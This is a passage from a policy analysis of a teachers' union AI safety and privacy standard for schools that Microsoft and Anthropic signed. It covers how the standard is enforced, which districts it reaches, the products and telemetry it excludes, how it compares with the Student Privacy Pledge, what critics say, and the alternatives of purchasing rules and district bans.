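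The standard also lacks a clause on destroying models like the one in the Edmodo order. If a company trained a model on school data despite the ban, a court might order it to delete the model, but the academy or the district would have to argue for that remedy.

### Who can enforce it

If the academy thinks Microsoft has broken the terms, the two sides must first discuss a remedy. Microsoft then has a "reasonable" time to fix the problem, with no fixed deadline. The academy cannot revoke Microsoft's recognition over an unfinished fix if the company is working on it diligently. Disagreements go to senior representatives of both sides.

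The academy or the AFT may revoke recognition only after that. Microsoft would then have to stop claiming to meet the standard and record the removal on a public web page. The academy must normally give the company five business days to comment on any public statement before releasing it.

This process is close to how the Future of Privacy Forum handled companies that signed the Student Privacy Pledge, and a company could stretch it out for months. Unlike the Forum, the academy has a signed contract, so it can sue and can ask a court for an immediate order to stop forbidden training or another serious, continuing harm.

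A district can enforce the terms itself once they are in its agreement with the company. It can then end the agreement over a serious breach that the company doesn't fix, and claim damages. But the remedies are those "available under its agreement", so an existing cap on damages would presumably still apply. The district would also struggle to put a figure on its loss, because a school whose pupils' essays trained a model has not lost money in any obvious way. A court order to stop the breach is therefore probably more useful to it than damages.

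Parents and pupils get no right to sue under the standard. The clause promising families plain-language guides states that no third party may rely on it or enforce it. California's new right to sue vendors would give families more than the standard does.

### Is every district covered?

Gioino reported that Smith said the protections would take effect on November 1 for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing. The signed text is narrower. A company must make the protections available "upon request" within 90 days of signing, by December 6 for Microsoft, and the principles bind the company only in its dealings with customers that have opted in.

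Microsoft's written summary, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, is consistent with the contract. It states that from November 1 the company will make the protections "available" to every district, which can add them to an existing agreement without renegotiating it. In early December a Microsoft executive, Justin Spelhaug, told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in doing so. The United States has roughly 13,000 districts. The districts' interest in adding the protections suggests that they do not apply automatically.

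A district that wants to rely on the standard should therefore have it written into its contract. Smith's reported remark might help a regulator argue that Microsoft had misled schools, but it would protect a district much less than a contract clause.

The AFT's description of the standard also differs from the text in Anthropic's case. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), the AFT said the standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, the company's AI product for school staff. But Anthropic's copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction text has the same "upon request" clause as Microsoft's. The two copies also have the same version number, definitions and ban on training, though Anthropic's is 29 pages long and Microsoft's is 31.

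Anthropic may intend to give every district the terms, which the text allows. That would be slightly awkward, because its *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) requires both sides to agree in writing before a public district's rights change in the middle of an order. The clause exists to stop Anthropic from imposing worse terms, and the company would be unlikely to use it to withhold better ones. Anthropic's ordinary K-12 terms already bar it from training on schools' content, an important promise that covers even districts that never ask for the new terms.

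Anthropic's K-12 terms require disputes to go to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, and the addendum lifts that requirement only where state law forbids it. In other states, a district that tries to enforce the standard might win its case without the public learning what went wrong.

### Products and data outside the standard

The standard covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for pupils, teachers and school administrators. It excludes general-purpose software for productivity, communication, search, cloud computing and workplace assistance, even when schools license it. The Student Privacy Pledge had the same loophole, but it is harder to defend here because Microsoft sells to schools and offices under the same Word, Teams and Copilot brands, and a pupil cannot tell which features the company designed mainly for education. A district should ask Microsoft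 for a list of covered products before it signs, because the contract doesn't contain one.

The standard excludes cloud and development products, which matters for apps built on another company's model. It would probably not have applied to the prompts that AllHere's chatbot sent to Microsoft, because AllHere was the customer and the service was a general one. Sparks reported that the standard covers data handled by outside vendors such as PowerSchool and the AI tutor Khanmigo, but under the contract's wording it does so only when the vendor is Microsoft's subprocessor.

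The standard also doesn't cover teachers who sign up on their own, because it applies to use under an agreement between a school body and the company. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026, free for any verified teacher. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, lets a district hold the privacy agreement and moves teachers who joined earlier with a district email address into the district's managed account. That is the right fix, but it works only where the district takes up the offer. Elsewhere, teachers are covered by Anthropic's own terms, under which the company also promises not to train its models on the data.

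Claude for Teachers is for adults only, so pupils' data enters it when teachers upload pupils' work. Anthropic clarified in August that uploading this work without further district approval might break FERPA, Sparks reported. Teachers may not know that they need permission.

The standard lets companies keep data on how people use the software, which it calls telemetry, for purposes including "product improvements", provided nobody could reasonably link it to a pupil or teacher. Companies may not use it for advertising, profiling or training generative models. The ban on training with pupils' own words covers every kind of AI model, so the narrower wording for telemetry may leave room to train other kinds, including seemingly harmless ones such as a model that predicts when the service will be busy.

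Sparks is more worried about the de-identification itself. Studies show that AI models can often identify people in anonymised data by combining background facts and writing style, though none of those studies used school data. Her example is a pupil whose essay about a family holiday in Maine, read alongside two teachers' uploads, could reveal his dyslexia and his parents' divorce. Under the standard, the essay is student data and cannot become telemetry. The risk is that Microsoft judges usage records to be anonymous when an outsider could still identify people from them. The standard's text does not require an independent test of that judgement.

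The standard also leaves some duties with schools. Where the company acts as a processor, the district must get any parental consent that COPPA requires for children under 13 or turn the product off. This arrangement is fairer than Edmodo's because Microsoft has promised plain-language guides and a way to record which children have consent, but it is still a lot of work for a small district.

### Proof on request

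The company has to provide several of the most useful proofs only if somebody asks. They include the yearly statement, signed by a senior officer, that it did not train on school data; the records showing that it stayed within the safety exception; and confirmation that it has completed a deletion. The academy will probably ask for the yearly statement, which is on its annual checklist. Districts are less likely to know that they can request a deletion notice. The officer does not sign under penalty of perjury, although the Chicago settlement over Naviance requires vendors to do so.

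The company must also have outside certificates. One is SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether security controls worked over a period of months. Others certify compliance with international standards for security, privacy and AI management. Microsoft's copy of the agreement lists the security and privacy certificates for Microsoft 365 as valid until July 2027. The AI certificate is still pending, with a target of December 31, 2027, so Microsoft could go without it for almost 16 months of the two-year agreement.

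The yearly penetration test, in which outsiders try to break in, is probably worth more than these certificates. Microsoft must fix any serious faults within 30 days and send the academy a summary. Illuminate, by contrast, could keep its poor grade private and delay the repairs.

A company can leave the standard on 60 days' notice. Districts that have already written the terms into their contracts would keep them, and the bans on training and sale would also survive. But the academy would lose most of its ability to check on the company, and districts that had not yet asked for the terms would lose their chance to do so. A company that left within the first year might also avoid paying for an independent study, due within 12 months, of how its products serve different groups of pupils.

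### The standard beside the pledge

The Student Privacy Pledge is the nearest precedent. The union's text is stricter on most points, but the pledge was broader on two.

| Issue | Student Privacy Pledge | National AI Safety and Privacy Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Improving products with pupils' data | Allowed for educational products | Banned, including model training, apart from safety uses |
| De-identified data | Exempt, with no definition | No model training on pupils' work; telemetry may improve products |
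| General-purpose products | Excluded | Excluded |
| A teacher signs up alone | Covered, if the product was | Not covered |
| Deletion | When no longer needed | Within 180 days of a request, with separate backup limits |
| Breach notice | No deadline | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None required | Certificates and yearly penetration tests |
| Sale of the company | Buyer had to accept the same terms | No specific clause |
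| Enforcement | FTC and states, through deception law | The academy and districts by contract, as well as the FTC and states |

The lack of a clause covering a company's sale matters little for Microsoft. It could matter for a smaller company that signs later, since ConnectEDU's pupils learned of its sale only after their records had moved. The standard's ban on transferring data to third parties would help, but a bankruptcy court would decide how much.

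### The case for signing, and the critics

Weingarten argued that nobody else was going to act. She said in the AFT announcement that FERPA's drafters "never envisioned the advent of AI" and that anything short of legally enforceable terms was "simply a wish list". The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, said the agreement lets districts end contracts and seek damages. Spelhaug told Keierleber that companies have a special responsibility until lawmakers act.

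This argument is good but limited. A district with one part-time technology officer could not have negotiated these terms with Microsoft. It can now ask for them, and the company has promised to help. The agreement also took months, while California's limits on training AI with student data will not take effect until mid-2027.

Some of the publicity overstated the contract's protections. The contract lets a district approve student tracking in writing and exempts two Microsoft tools that coach pupils in public speaking, although the AFT said that "students can never be tracked". The ban on AI grading without human review does not bind schools, because the academy has only promised to teach educators that they must not do it.

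Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it does not address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being, Keierleber reported. She is right that a privacy contract can't settle whether a fourth grader should read with an AI program at all. The standard does have some rules on well-being, including a ban on chatbots that simulate friendship, but her criticism holds for learning. The children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the deal but faulted Congress for leaving the job to unions, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

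Before Anthropic signed, the National Education Policy Center published a commentary attacking the union's cooperation with the company. It objected that Anthropic was asking teachers for images of their staff IDs and encouraging them to upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance. The standard requires companies to collect only what the product strictly needs, which should limit some of this, but a company that designs a product around rosters can say it needs them.

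The more serious worry is that the academy, which would have to revoke Microsoft's recognition, depends on funding from Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog's compilation for union members, complained that neither the partners' contracts nor a full account of the payments was public. There is no evidence that the money softened the terms, and Weingarten publicly criticised the companies' delays while taking it. But revoking a funder's recognition would be much harder than criticising the funder. A district's own contract doesn't have this weakness, which is another reason to write the terms into one.

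### Rules set by the buyer

Public purchasing rules are another way to get similar protections. The Federation of American Scientists (a Washington policy group) and the privacy group EPIC have both made proposals along these lines. Under a purchasing rule, a state or district sets conditions that an AI product must meet before purchase. The company doesn't have to agree to a general standard, but it loses the sale if it doesn't meet the conditions, and it can't leave on 60 days' notice. The same conditions would apply to Google and OpenAI.

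A purchasing rule also applies before any data moves. The union's text includes a possible model, a 25-item checklist that the academy must complete before it uses a product with real data. Among other things, the academy must test the deletion and export tools and review the list of subprocessors. The checklist binds only the academy, but a district could copy it into its purchasing rules now.

Much school software, however, never goes through a purchasing office. Claude for Teachers is free, as Edmodo's basic version was. Competitive bidding doesn't guarantee a good choice either, since Los Angeles chose AllHere over two other bidders. A rule works only if someone has the time and skill to check the answers, and small districts, which most need the help, have the least of both. If each district wrote its own conditions, vendors would also face thousands of versions. State rules would be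 more practical, and they could use the union's text as a starting point. The two approaches differ mainly in who sets the terms. The AFT had to bargain with Microsoft over every clause, while a state can set conditions that a company would never have volunteered.

### Districts that chose a ban

The two largest districts in the country went further and restricted pupils' use of AI. At the start of September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use themselves. Keierleber says it covers elementary and middle schools, while Sparks says it also covers most high schools. Los Angeles followed within days with broad restrictions for pupils of all ages. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools, Gioino reported.

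Despite the union's contract, Weingarten wants no pupil-facing AI in elementary schools, and Mulgrew supports New York's moratorium. He told Sparks that teachers trained in AI should examine the products before the city considers ending the moratorium.

A ban is the simplest privacy safeguard because a company cannot train on an essay it never receives, and nobody has to check a certificate. But the ban covers only pupils' tools, so a teacher can still paste a class's essays into an AI product for staff. Pupils can also use their own accounts, where neither the ban nor the union's standard protects them.

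A district also needs its suppliers' cooperation. Google told districts that opted out of its AI features that they would lose access to its search engine, according to Keierleber. Los Angeles had already turned off AI summaries in search results on school devices, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google. The union's standard forbids barriers to changing providers, but it excludes search, so it would not have helped here even if Google had signed.
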